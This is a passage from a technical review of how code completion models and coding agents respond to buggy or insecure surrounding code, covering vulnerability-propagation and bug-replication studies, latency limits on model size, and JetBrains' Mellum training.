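The obvious follow-up experiment would give a current completion-tuned model the code before and after the cursor and vary the quality of each. A short search of recent preprints found no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, but it was not aimed at work on naming or readability, so relevant studies may exist. The closest recent experiments vary code elsewhere in a project, which is relevant to autocomplete because products retrieve snippets from other files. These experiments measure security more than ordinary correctness, and they test general-purpose models given a written task.

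Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) built the 145 tasks in *A.S.E 2.0* from publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they took the last version before the fix and removed the code that the fix had changed. The model received the rest of that file, a description of what the missing code should do and selected code from the project. Nothing indicated that the task involved security. The researchers then ran ordinary tests on the result and attacked it with a working exploit. They use the term "correct but exploitable" for code that passes the tests but on which the exploit succeeds.

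In 74 of the tasks, the project contained a similar piece of code with the same weakness. Adding one such example to the context raised the share of code that was correct but exploitable by 6.3 percentage points, even though the context also included code that showed how to do it safely. Irrelevant code of the same length in the same position raised the share by only 0.6 points, so the increase came mainly from the example's content rather than its length or position.

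Flawed examples increased the share of exploitable outputs only modestly compared with the baseline, which was already high. When the model was given only the file itself, 44.3% of all outputs were correct but exploitable, and only 12.6% were correct and secure. Yu and colleagues also labelled the exploitable outputs by likely cause. About a fifth closely resembled an insecure example in the context, whereas 44% came from prompts that lacked the necessary safeguard, so missing information seems to have been the larger problem.

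The study also shows how retrieval can bring insecure examples into the context. With one method that searches for similar code, the share of secure outputs rose from 13.5% with no retrieved code to 16.6% with 8,000 tokens of it, then fell to 14.6% with 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of contexts with an insecure example rose from 41% to 90%. Similarity search can also help. In an image library, it happened to retrieve a check for zero-sized images from the reader for one format. GPT-5.4 reproduced the check in the reader for another format, and its code resisted the exploit in every run. With four other selections of context that lacked the check, the model's code was exploitable in every run.

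A renaming experiment offers slight evidence that the readability of the surrounding code affects the security of the output. When the researchers gave a safeguard a neutral name throughout the project, the share of secure outputs fell by 3.1 percentage points. The code still worked the same way, so the drop reflects the loss of information in the original name.

The effect is much larger in coding agents, which explore a project on their own before writing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) prepared 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in each pair had the same missing code and description, and differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, for example whether it checked the size of an array. Across five agents, the share of secure implementations was on average 35.4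 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

In this experiment, a secure completion was possible even with the flaw present. The researchers put the project's original fix into both versions of every project and confirmed that the exploit then failed. The C and C++ projects had no neutral version, a limitation shared with the Codex test, so the gap combines help from the secure code with harm from the insecure code.

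In a companion experiment, three agents wrote new web applications in a workspace that was either empty or held up to five finished, unrelated applications. Compared with the empty workspace, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. These effects are far smaller than in the C and C++ tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agents in those tasks depended more on existing code because they could not write the missing part without it.

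Warnings worked about as well as the comment in the Codex prompts had. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 11 and 32 points, depending on the agent and the wording. Telling them to follow the project's style widened it to between 39 and 55 points. This matters because completion vendors train their models to match a project's style.

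The agents appear to copy specific patterns that fit the task. When Sun and colleagues used neighbouring web applications whose weaknesses could not occur in the new one, they found only small and inconsistent changes in the security of the agents' code. When the neighbours had a single type of weakness, the increase was mainly in that type. The hidden-quality argument predicts a more general decline, because agents that inferred a careless author should write less secure code after seeing insecure code of any sort. Whether a small completion model would be equally selective is unknown.

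When asked to review vulnerable code they had just written, three of the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead to explain the code, they attributed it in 76.5% of cases to following similar code elsewhere in the project. These explanations may not describe what caused the output, but the reviews come close to what Chen and colleagues meant by capability, since the models wrote flaws they could identify. The models are also heavily post-trained and much more capable than any that produce ghost text. General post-training therefore doesn't remove the influence of flawed context, though training aimed at this problem might.

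*SoK* (2025) found no effect. It showed models either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 functions, which covered 75 types of weakness. Models that saw patched code reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models that saw vulnerable code, and the paper concludes that current models resist picking up flaws from a single example. This comparison doesn't show that the output was safe. The result conflicts with the 6.3-point effect that Yu and colleagues measured after inserting one example, which suggests that the effect depends on how closely the example fits the task or on how the experimenters detect a flaw.

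Fewer studies test conditions close to those in an editor. Sun and colleagues describe a study by Lyu and others in which insecure patterns in the context an editor collects, including recent edits, carried over into next-edit suggestions. *Comment Traps* (2025) planted faulty code inside comments and tested Copilot and Cursor directly. In nearly all of this work, researchers chose which flaw the model would see. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) instead asks models to complete code with a history of real bugs.

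## Experiments on lines where programmers once wrote bugs

A Java method that compares two paths, `p1` and `p2`, once contained these lines:

```java
PathIterator iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
PathIterator iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

The second line should use `p2`. Somebody probably copied the line above and changed only one of the two numbers. A later version of the file corrects the mistake, so researchers can give a model everything above the faulty line and see whether it writes the bug or the fix. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Liwei Guo, Sixiang Ye and colleagues gave this case to GPT-3.5, and it wrote `p1` again.

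The line above the cut is correct here, whereas *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* uses code with planted flaws. A real bug and its fix share the same prefix, so the quality of the context doesn't vary. These experiments measure how far a model imitates common programming mistakes. They can't show that a model matches the quality of the surrounding code, because a model that ignored that quality might still write `p1` in both careful and careless files.

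### Two bugs for every fix

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test, reported in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*. They started from ManySStuBs4J, a public collection of bugs from Java projects, each fixed by changing a single statement. They removed cases where the fix came with other changes to the code, because a newly added variable, for example, could reveal the fix. After they also removed duplicates, 16,899 bug-fix pairs remained.

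Each model wrote one completion per pair. The largest Codex model wrote the exact bug 4,452 times and the exact fix 2,267 times. Across nine models from three families, the ratio of bugs to fixes ranged from 1.3 to 2.1. Most completions matched neither version. Jesse and colleagues read 401 of these from Codex and found that about 90% were wrong. A programmer had originally written the bug on every line in the collection, so the team also counts Codex's 2,267 fixes, 13% of its completions, as bugs it would have helped to avoid.

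In a side experiment, the team changed the context by using another model to generate a comment about the missing line and its neighbours, which they put above the cut. For the largest Codex model, a comment based on the correct line lowered the ratio from 1.96 to 1.03, and one based on the buggy line lowered it to about 1.56. For the largest CodeGen model, the comment based on the correct line lowered the ratio from 1.30 to 1.10, while the one based on the buggy line raised it to about 1.54. But each comment describes the line the model has to write, so a faulty comment is closer to a wrong instruction than to a sign of a careless author.

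### What the models had seen before

Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019. OpenAI collected the training data for Codex later, so the data probably included many of the fixed files, but nobody outside OpenAI could check. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues reran the test on the same 16,899 pairs with models whose training code is largely public. They used three sizes of StarCoder2, an open code model; SmolLM3, a small general model from Hugging Face; and the 4-billion-parameter base version of Mellum. The training data for all of these models included The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code, but Mellum's also included unpublished data.

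The team checked whether The Stack v2 contained a given line by searching an index of fingerprints of 50-character pieces, taken at regular intervals from every file. They extended each buggy and each fixed line with neighbouring code to 99 characters, not counting spaces, because any stretch of that length must contain at least one complete piece. The index matches only exact copies, so the same mistake with different variable names counts as unseen.

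The training data contained neither the bug nor the fix for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, both for 13% and only the bug for 7%.

Each model then wrote five completions per prefix, sampling tokens with some randomness. In all four groups, the models reproduced bugs substantially more often than fixes. Bugs were most frequent where the training data contained only the bug, and least frequent where it contained neither version. Where the training data contained only the fix, StarCoder2 wrote the fix slightly more often, and SmolLM3 hardly more often.

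The unseen pairs are the most informative because their files were never in the training data. The models still produced more bugs than fixes on these pairs, which memory of the exact line doesn't explain. They had either learned something more general about the mistakes programmers make or seen near-copies that the index misses.

The effect of exposure is harder to interpret because the pairs were not randomly assigned to the groups. Where the training data contained only the bug, the bug had survived for an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to the project), compared with 6,169 for all pairs. A long-lived bug has more time to spread into copies of the project, but it may also have survived because it looks right. Jesse and colleagues had already noticed that the bugs Codex reproduced took a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 where Codex wrote the fix.

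StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters wrote bugs at similar rates, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that more parameters alone may not remove the tendency. In the 2023 results, CodeGen's ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 to 1.30 as the model grew from 350 million to 16 billion parameters. The largest model still wrote more bugs than the smallest (4,299 compared with 3,709) because it reproduced more of both the bugs and the fixes. Neither result contradicts the planted-bug test of Codex, where the gap between good and bad examples widened with model size, because a larger model can be no more prone to common mistakes and still react more strongly to bad context.

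### Scoring the fix higher and still writing the bug

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also scored the two lines directly. They recorded the probability that a model gave each token of the bug and of the fix after the same prefix, then combined each line's probabilities into a single score in several ways. The table shows how often the fix scored higher under two of these methods, as a range across StarCoder2-7B, Mellum and SmolLM3.

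| Versions in the training data | Lowest token probability | Geometric mean of the token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 68–72% | 54–64% |
| Only the bug | 77–79% | 44–47% |
| Both | 73–77% | 49–51% |
| Neither | 76–79% | 56–57% |

Judged by its least likely token, the fix wins in 68 to 79% of pairs, yet the same models write the bug more often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between what a model has learned and what sampling produces from it. Simple arithmetic may account for much of it. The probability of writing a whole line is the product of all its token probabilities, and the lowest is only one of them. Suppose a bug and its fix differ in their last three tokens:

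| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.108 |
| Fix | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.054 |

The fix has the higher minimum, but the model writes the bug twice as often.

The geometric mean, which is the product adjusted for length, is closer to the chance that a model writes the line. By that measure, the fix has a small advantage for unseen pairs and none where the training data contained only the bug. Even a 57% win rate is consistent with the models' output, because the score counts every pair equally, including those where the model would hardly ever write either line, while the output reflects only the pairs where it did write one.

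Ties also make the lowest-token measure hard to interpret. A bug and its fix share every token up to the first difference, so if the least likely token falls in that shared part, the two lines score the same. The published percentages always add up to 100%, so the tables either assign ties to one side or leave them out. For wrong-number bugs where the training data contained only the fix, Mellum's results cover 35 pairs on this measure but 118 on the geometric mean, which suggests that ties were left out. The stable preference for fixes may therefore be based on only some of the pairs.

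One of the paper's results for Mellum looks like a copying error. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, so the two measures must favour the same line in every pair. They do for StarCoder2 and SmolLM3, but for Mellum they disagree where the training data contained only one version, and its perplexity figures there are the same as those for the other two groups. The paper says Mellum still favours the fix where the training data contained only the bug, but Mellum's geometric mean favours the bug there, as it does for the other models.

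The results also depended on the type of mistake. For wrong operators, the kind of bug used in the 2023 planted-bug study, every model scored the fix higher regardless of which versions were in its training data. For wrong numbers, the training data made a difference. Using the geometric mean, Mellum scored the fix higher in 87 pairs and the bug higher in 31 when the training data contained only the fix. When it contained only the bug, Mellum scored the bug higher in 102 pairs and the fix higher in 56. For mistakes with a unary operator, such as a missing "not", the models scored the bug higher even when the training data contained only the fix, though Mellum's result is based on 23 pairs.

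### Lines selected because someone got them wrong

Al-Kaswan and colleagues caution that the collection may make bugs look more likely. It contains only mistakes that got past testing, and perhaps review, before someone noticed them. These are often natural slips, so a model that predicts what programmers write will tend to predict them too.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. If programmers make mistakes on 1% of 1,000 easy lines and 60% of 100 tricky lines, they write 10 + 60 = 70 bugs in 1,100 lines, or about 6%, and most of those bugs are on tricky lines. A model that made mistakes exactly as often as the programmers on each kind of line would get 94% of all lines right, but it would write the bug on about 52% of the 70 lines where the programmers did. A ratio of two bugs to one fix therefore doesn't mean that a model writes more bugs than correct code in general,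 or that it is worse than the programmers it learned from.

The code above the cut may also allow several reasonable continuations. For example, if a fix changed a waiting time from 10 seconds to 30, the earlier code in the file may not show that 30 was right.

### Bug-prone and ordinary lines from the same files

Guo and colleagues compared bug-prone lines with ordinary ones. They took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of real Java bugs, and matched each with a correct line of the same type, from the same file where possible. They gave seven models the code above each line, in some cases with an instruction to continue it, and examined the first line each model wrote. The table gives the percentage of lines that the models reproduced exactly.

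| Model | Fixed version | Buggy version | Ordinary line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 27.8 | 33.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 29.9 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 10.4 | 7.7 | 26.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.2 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 5.7 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| CodeGen-350M | 5.5 | 4.8 | 16.7 |

Every model reproduced ordinary lines more often than the fixed versions of bug-prone lines. Part of the gap arises because a bug-prone line has two known versions, buggy and fixed, and a model may produce either. But even when both versions count, every model except GPT-4o reproduced bug-prone lines less often than ordinary ones. GPT-4, for example, reproduced 23.1% of the bug-prone lines and 29.9% of the ordinary ones.

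Poor surrounding code probably doesn't explain the difference, since most of the ordinary lines presumably come from the same files. The buggy lines are harder, which is presumably why programmers got them wrong. A test of whether output quality follows the quality of the surrounding code would place the same line in better and worse files.

In total, the seven models reproduced the fix 495 times and the bug 415 times, whereas Jesse and colleagues found that bugs outnumbered fixes two to one. The fixes in Defects4J may be well represented in training data, because researchers widely use it to test automatic repair. For their main finding, that models are about equally likely to write correct and buggy code, Guo and colleagues also counted lines that only resembled one version more than the other. Counted this way, the models averaged 151 correct and 149 buggy lines each. The team didn't run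 the code, and a line that resembles the fix can still be wrong, so the exact matches are firmer evidence.

Of GPT-4o's buggy lines, 83% were identical to the historical bug, compared with 15% of Gemma's. The share across all models is 40% according to the paper's published counts, but 44% according to its abstract. Guo and colleagues interpret exact matches as memorised training data, but they did not check that data. Their interpretation gets some support from newer bugs. GPT-4o exactly reproduced only 6.2% of the bugs in a collection from October 2021 to September 2023, compared with 27.8% in Defects4J, though the two collections may also differ in difficulty.

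The pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It reproduced 13.9% of the fixes and 11.9% of the bugs. Generating several completions and choosing the most typical one didn't help much either, since this can remove an occasional mistake but not one that most of the completions share. Among the chosen lines that resembled either the bug or the fix, about half still resembled the bug.

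### The missing suffix and the missing tuning

All three studies gave the models only the code above the line. Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out fill-in-the-middle because SmolLM3 doesn't support it and the largest StarCoder2 does it poorly after errors in its training. In an editor, a model that also sees the code below the cursor could avoid some of these bugs. For example, if `p2` doesn't appear below the gap in the path method, the gap is the last place where the method could fetch the contents of `p2`.

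The 2026 study also used the base version of Mellum, without JetBrains' later completion tuning. Its results were nearly identical to StarCoder2's, so before that tuning, a model built for autocomplete was about as prone to repeating common mistakes as a general code model. Testing a tuned Mellum on the same pairs, with the suffix in the prompt, would show whether the later training reduces this tendency.

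## Why completion models stay small, and what results on model size imply

Mellum has only 4 billion parameters partly because a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the line. In OpenAI's 2021 test of Codex, buggy examples hurt the performance of larger models more than that of smaller ones. That trend probably has more to do with how capable the models were than with their parameter counts, and a small model trained today can be more capable than the largest Codex. The result therefore doesn't necessarily favour the small models in completion products.

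### How long a programmer will wait

Pavlichenko and colleagues designed Mellum so that 90% of requests would finish within 500 milliseconds. The model and the data it was processing also had to fit on a cost-efficient graphics processor (GPU), and JetBrains planned for one with at least 80 GB of memory. *SynConfRoute* (2026), a paper on completion with small models, gives a stricter target of under 200 milliseconds for production systems. In its tests on a workstation, 11 of 23 small and mid-sized models met that target.

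GitHub had the same problem with next-edit suggestions. Smaller general-purpose models were fast but gave poor suggestions, and larger ones were accurate but too slow for an editor. GitHub therefore trained its own model, partly on data distilled from larger models.

The size of Copilot's models is less clear. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1, the basis of Copilot's completion model in 2025. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) outlines the architecture of a newer system's model but gives no parameter count. The evidence that completion models are small therefore comes mainly from JetBrains and open models.

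The smallest models run on the programmer's own computer. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes one with about 100 million parameters that JetBrains ships with all its editors. The editor teams could give the feature memory equal to roughly 20 to 40% of the editor's own use, so JetBrains stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 32, which shrank the model from almost 400 MB to slightly over 100 MB. On a laptop with an Apple M2 Max chip, a suggestion took about 50 milliseconds to appear.

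The local model's input is also small, at most 1,536 tokens, and consists of the file's path and the code above the cursor. JetBrains removes all comments from it, so a comment warning that the code below is faulty would never reach the model. Many experiments give a model only the code above the cursor, so they resemble this product, at least in its 2024 versions, more closely than they resemble current cloud products.

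Short suggestions also save time. JetBrains limits this feature to a single line. *Context Composing for Full Line Code Completion* (2024) reports that users often found single-line completion handy and needed multi-line completion only in some situations.

### The time each token takes

For each token a language model writes, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. When a GPU serves a single request, this reading usually takes longer than the calculation itself. That sets a minimum time per token:

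$$t_{\text{token}} \ge \frac{\text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}$$

The table applies the formula with an assumed bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, roughly that of the Nvidia H100, the GPU JetBrains uses to run Mellum.

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Weights | Minimum per token | Minimum for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16 | 8 GB | 2.4 ms | 0.12 s |
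| 12 billion (the largest Codex) | 16 | 24 GB | 7.2 ms | 0.36 s |
| 70 billion | 8 | 70 GB | 21 ms | 1.0 s |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 42 ms | 2.1 s |

The 4-billion-parameter model could generate fifty tokens, or a few lines of code, and leave most of JetBrains' 500-millisecond limit for the network, searching for snippets and processing the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would generate about a dozen tokens within the limit, even if nothing else took any time.

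Real models take much longer per token than these minimums. In *Mellum2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) timed Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on one H100 at 8 bits per parameter. It wrote 193 tokens per second, or one every 5.2 milliseconds, while the formula gives a minimum of about 2.1 milliseconds. The extra time probably goes on work that the formula leaves out, such as processing the prompt and running the layers one after another. In JetBrains' tests of similar designs, the number of layers affected the speed of a single request most. The formula can therefore rule out a model that is far too big, but it can't predict how fast a small one will be.

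At 193 tokens per second, a product would return fewer than 100 tokens in 500 milliseconds. The benchmark's responses averaged 256 tokens, which JetBrains considers typical of its completion traffic. A response of that length would take about 1.3 seconds. To meet the 500-millisecond target at that speed, a product would have to return shorter completions or show the first lines before the rest are ready.

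A model's size in bytes can affect its speed more than its number of parameters. In *SynConfRoute*, a model with 3 billion parameters took 0.15 seconds per completion and one with 1.5 billion took 0.16. The paper recommends roughly 4 bits per parameter for the larger model and 8 for the smaller. If the timings used those precisions, each model had about 1.5 GB of weights to read per token, which would explain why halving the parameters saved no time.

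A vendor can also speed up a model by splitting it across several GPUs, which read their shares of the weights at the same time. Across eight H100s, the minimum time for the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would fall to 5.2 milliseconds per token, or about a quarter of a second for 50 tokens. Latency alone therefore doesn't rule out a large model. Cost is the harder limit, because an editor can send requests many times a minute and programmers ignore many of the suggestions.

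### Ways around the limit

Vendors have several ways to run more capable models without making completions slower. Some affect only speed, but others can also change what the model writes, including how it responds to flawed code.

**Mixture of experts.** Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. Mellum 2, JetBrains' 2026 successor to Mellum, uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, so only 2.5 billion of its 12 billion parameters are active for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the formula gives a minimum of 0.75 milliseconds per token, compared with 3.6 milliseconds for a 12-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters.

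The measured gain was smaller. Mellum 2 generated 192 tokens per second for a single request, almost exactly as many as Qwen2.5-7B, although it used about a third as many weights per token. Under heavy load, it produced 21% more tokens than Qwen2.5-7B and 79% more than Qwen3-8B, another open model. JetBrains' *Introducing Mellum2* (2026) claims more than twice the speed of similar-sized models. Neither comparison shows a gain that large, but both Qwen models have fewer total parameters than Mellum 2.

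JetBrains still had good reason to choose this design. Kojic and colleagues tried many conventional designs, and none consistently beat Qwen2.5-7B on quality within the time limit. They could have made Mellum 2 faster by using 2 experts instead of 8, which cut latency by a factor of about 1.5 but lowered quality.

Mellum 2 is a general coding assistant that also chats and uses tools, so its speed shows what is feasible for completion, but not which model now produces the ghost text in JetBrains editors. It also makes "small" ambiguous, because it stores what it has learned in 12 billion parameters but needs only as much compute to run as a much smaller model.

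**Serving many requests together.** A GPU can read the weights once and generate a token for each of many requests. Under full load, Mellum 2 produced 5,179 tokens per second across all requests, about 27 times its speed on a single request. Serving requests together lowers the cost per suggestion but doesn't make any suggestion arrive sooner.

A model has to process the prompt before it can write a suggestion. In JetBrains' local completion feature, processing the prompt took 3 to 10 times as long as writing the suggestion. The software can cache the intermediate results and reuse them if the next prompt begins the same way, as it usually does while someone is typing.

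Small details of the prompt determine how much cached computation the software can reuse. The new Copilot system puts the cursor position at the end of the prompt, after the file and the recent edits, because a marker inside the file would move with nearly every keystroke and prevent reuse of everything after it. JetBrains' local feature at first fills only half of the available context, so that new lines can be added without starting over. Semenkin and colleagues report that their caching made the model significantly faster in over 90% of real cases, with almost no loss of quality. But the model sometimes sees less of the file, so this kind of caching can remove either a flawed function or a good one from the context.

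An editor can also cache whole suggestions. The earlier Copilot system could make up to four model calls in a row before it showed anything. GitHub and Microsoft first merged the models for nearby and distant edits into one that can return several edits at once, and the editor stored the later ones until the programmer reached them. In a randomised test with users, the merged model wrote 58.93% fewer tokens per response, but the time before a suggestion appeared fell by only 6.77%. This may be because completion, which makes up more than 70% of the opportunities for a suggestion, uses a separate model that didn't change in this test. The token count leaves that model out.

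In **speculative decoding**, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model's weights are read once for the whole group instead of once for each token. The software keeps the tokens before the first one the large model rejects, then continues from there.

With the right rule for accepting guesses, the finished text follows exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. A draft model that tends to copy bugs therefore can't make the result buggier. It only slows the process by causing more rejections. A vendor can use this method without changing how its model responds to flawed code.

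*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a draft model made a large mixture-of-experts model write 1.9 to 3.0 times as fast. The same speedup would cut the time the 70-billion-parameter model in the table takes to write 50 tokens from 2.1 seconds to between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, still too slow for JetBrains' target on a single GPU's bandwidth. During Mellum 2's pretraining, JetBrains added an extra layer that predicts one token further ahead and can serve as a built-in draft model.

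A diffusion language model works on a block of tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Beam's draft model is a diffusion model that proposes a whole block in a single pass. The main model still checks each block, so the output keeps the main model's probabilities. If a diffusion model wrote the final code itself, that guarantee would no longer hold, and experiments on left-to-right models would be weaker evidence of how it behaves.

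*Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes a system that answers with a local model of 121 million parameters and calls a large cloud model only when the programmer's actions suggest that the first attempt failed. The local model reached 73.8% of the performance of a leading 7-billion-parameter model. Combining the two reduced latency by up to 47.9% and use of the large model by an average of 46.3%. In such a product, two suggestions in the same file can come from models of very different sizes, so a finding about model size would apply to individual suggestions and not to the product as a whole.

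### Whether larger models lose more

Chen and colleagues expected the gap they had found in Codex to widen further as models improved. If they were right, a vendor that keeps its model small for speed would also limit how closely its completions match the quality of the surrounding code.

The gap in percentage points between a model's scores with clean and buggy context depends partly on its score with clean code. Suppose a bug in the context ruins 90% of the completions that a model would otherwise get right, whatever the model's size. A model that solves 40% of problems in clean code loses 36 points, and one that solves 70% loses 63. The second gap is 75% larger, even though the bug ruins the same share of each model's correct completions. Without the figures behind the Codex curves, it is hard to tell how much of the growing gap comes from larger models solving more problems in clean code.

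*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* gives figures for several sizes, including a CodeGen model with 16 billion parameters. In this table, the points lost are a model's score after a clean prefix minus its score after a buggy one. The share kept is the buggy score divided by the clean score.

| Model | Points lost, buggy-HumanEval | Share kept, buggy-HumanEval | Points lost, buggy-FixEval | Share kept, buggy-FixEval |
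|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 42.3 | 1.6% | 25.2 | 8.7% |
| CodeGen-2B | 51.8 | 5.6% | 33.5 | 11.4% |
| CodeGen-16B | 64.5 | 6.4% | 41.4 | 16.2% |
| InCoder-1B | 40.6 | 1.2% | 22.9 | 5.0% |
| InCoder-6B | 49.6 | 2.0% | 30.5 | 5.6% |

Within each family, every increase in size raises both the points lost to bugs and the share of the clean-code score that the model keeps, for artificial and human bugs alike. Whether larger models are more fragile therefore depends on the measure. Neither trend deserves much weight on its own, because several of the scores on buggy code are close to zero. CodeGen's retained share, for example, rises from 1.6% to 5.6% on a gain of only 2.4 points in its buggy-code score.

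Comparing the models' scores with and without the buggy partial code gives yet another answer. On buggy-HumanEval, CodeGen's score with the buggy code was 15% of its score without any partial code at 350 million parameters, 33% at 2 billion and 22% at 16 billion. On buggy-FixEval, the figure fell from 73% to 50% to 45% as the model grew. A larger model can solve more problems from the description alone, so there are more problems on which buggy code can make it fail.

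The closest measure of quality matching takes the completions a model wrote after buggy code and tests them in the clean program. On buggy-HumanEval, the smallest CodeGen model kept 73% of its clean score by this measure, and the 2-billion-parameter model, nearly six times the size, kept 74%. This result covers only one pair of models and one kind of bug, but it doesn't support the idea that smaller models are safer. Neither does the finding that three sizes of StarCoder2 reproduced historical bugs at similar rates, although that test didn't vary the quality of the context.

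The simplest measure for a programmer choosing between two models may be the score after flawed code, and the larger model did better on it in every pair. A small gap between the scores after clean and flawed code is no advantage if it comes from writing poor code in clean files too.

### Comparing models from different years

The Codex models shared a training method, so the larger models in that family were also more capable. The experiment therefore can't show whether size or capability made the gap grow. Among models from different years or with different training, the larger model is often not the more capable one.

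In the Codex paper, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the HumanEval problems. GPT-J, an open model trained on general text with some code, solved 11.6% with 6 billion parameters, 20 times as many.

The amount of training has changed even more since then. OpenAI trained the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of code. Starting from GPT-3 made this training converge faster but didn't improve the result. JetBrains pretrained the 4-billion-parameter Mellum on about 4 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 40 times as many as Codex.

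Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Mellum's training took about 13 times as much computation as Codex's training on code. Mellum's smaller size is a minor disadvantage by comparison. Chen and colleagues fitted a formula to their models in which prediction loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.13. According to that formula, cutting a model from 12 billion parameters to 4 billion, with the training otherwise unchanged, would raise the loss by about 15%.

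Mellum 2 allows a more direct comparison with Codex, because Kojic and colleagues also tested a 14-billion-parameter design after only 105 billion tokens of training. Both figures are close to those for Codex. The design solved 20.7% of the HumanEval problems, or 31.1% with the extra prediction layer, compared with 28.8% for Codex. The finished Mellum 2 is slightly smaller but had about 10.6 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by post-training. Its version for direct answers averaged 78.4% on stricter editions of HumanEval and a similar problem set. Solutions to these well-known problems in the newer training data may explain some of that gain, but hardly all of it.

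What a model was trained to do also matters. *SynConfRoute* compared Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which had fill-in-the-middle training, with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer mixture-of-experts model for coding agents. The newer model has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. On a version of HumanEval with gaps to fill, the smaller model solved 64.7% of the problems and the larger one solved 41.1%.

With 4 billion parameters, Mellum would rank near the top of the 2021 Codex family, which ranged from about 12 million to 12 billion. If the gap depends on capability rather than parameter count, Mellum probably belongs beyond the largest Codex model, where the trend predicts a wider gap. Chen and colleagues' forecast covered data and training time as well as parameters, and JetBrains reduced only the number of parameters.

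Capability is the more plausible explanation. To match the quality of its context, a model has to detect that the context is poor, and more training should improve that ability even if the network stays the same size. But newer models differ from Codex in ways that could narrow the gap, including cleaner training data and post-training aimed at useful suggestions, so the 2021 trend isn't enough to predict the net effect.

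An experimenter could separate the effects of size and training by running the Codex test on one model at several points during pretraining. If the gap widened, size couldn't be the cause, because the number of parameters would be the same each time. JetBrains has also released versions of Mellum 2 from before and after post-training, and testing both would show whether post-training narrows the gap again.

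The argument from size has some force only for the 100-million-parameter model that runs on the programmer's own machine, which is small even by 2021 standards. It may miss subtle bugs in the surrounding code and so be less influenced by them. It would still repeat common mistakes, and because it is less able to write good code in the first place, its output has less room to get worse when the surrounding code is poor.

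## How JetBrains trained its Mellum completion models

JetBrains announced Mellum as a proprietary code completion model in *Introducing Mellum* (2024). It has since published the training method and the weights of a base model, versions fine-tuned for completion, and versions that also went through preference tuning. Outsiders can therefore compare the model before and after completion tuning, which they can't do with closed products.

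JetBrains' results show that the tuning taught Mellum to write shorter completions that end in the right place. They don't show whether a tuned Mellum is less likely to write bad code in a bad file, because JetBrains removed poor-quality examples from its main test.

### Pretraining on public code

Pavlichenko and colleagues built the pretraining data from public collections of code, such as The Stack and The Stack v2, and added newer open-source files because the collections were out of date. They also included Wikipedia so the model could complete comments and text inside programs. They kept only files with permissive licences and removed personal information. They describe no filter for code quality, so carelessly written files presumably stayed in unless the collections had already filtered them out.

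JetBrains put half of the files into fill-in-the-middle (FIM) form, in suffix-prefix-middle order, so the code just above the gap comes immediately before the first token the model has to write. Training took about 14 days on 256 H100 GPUs.

The result was Mellum-4b-base, the version that Al-Kaswan and colleagues found to reproduce programmers' old bugs more often than the fixes. A more visible problem was that its suggestions were too long. In JetBrains' tests, they averaged 16 lines, about twice as many as the fine-tuned version's. The randomly cut middles it trained on could end anywhere, even halfway through the next function, so the model had little chance to learn where a programmer would want a suggestion to stop.

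### Fine-tuning on realistic gaps

For supervised fine-tuning, JetBrains used the same raw data but chose the gaps with an internal tool called Code Engine, which looked for meaningful pieces such as loop bodies and function bodies. In the `mean` function, a realistic cut removes the loop, whereas a random one might remove everything from the middle of `total = 0.0` to the middle of the return line. Programmers also pause halfway through a line or a word, so the tool started or ended some gaps there. No gap was longer than 700 characters.

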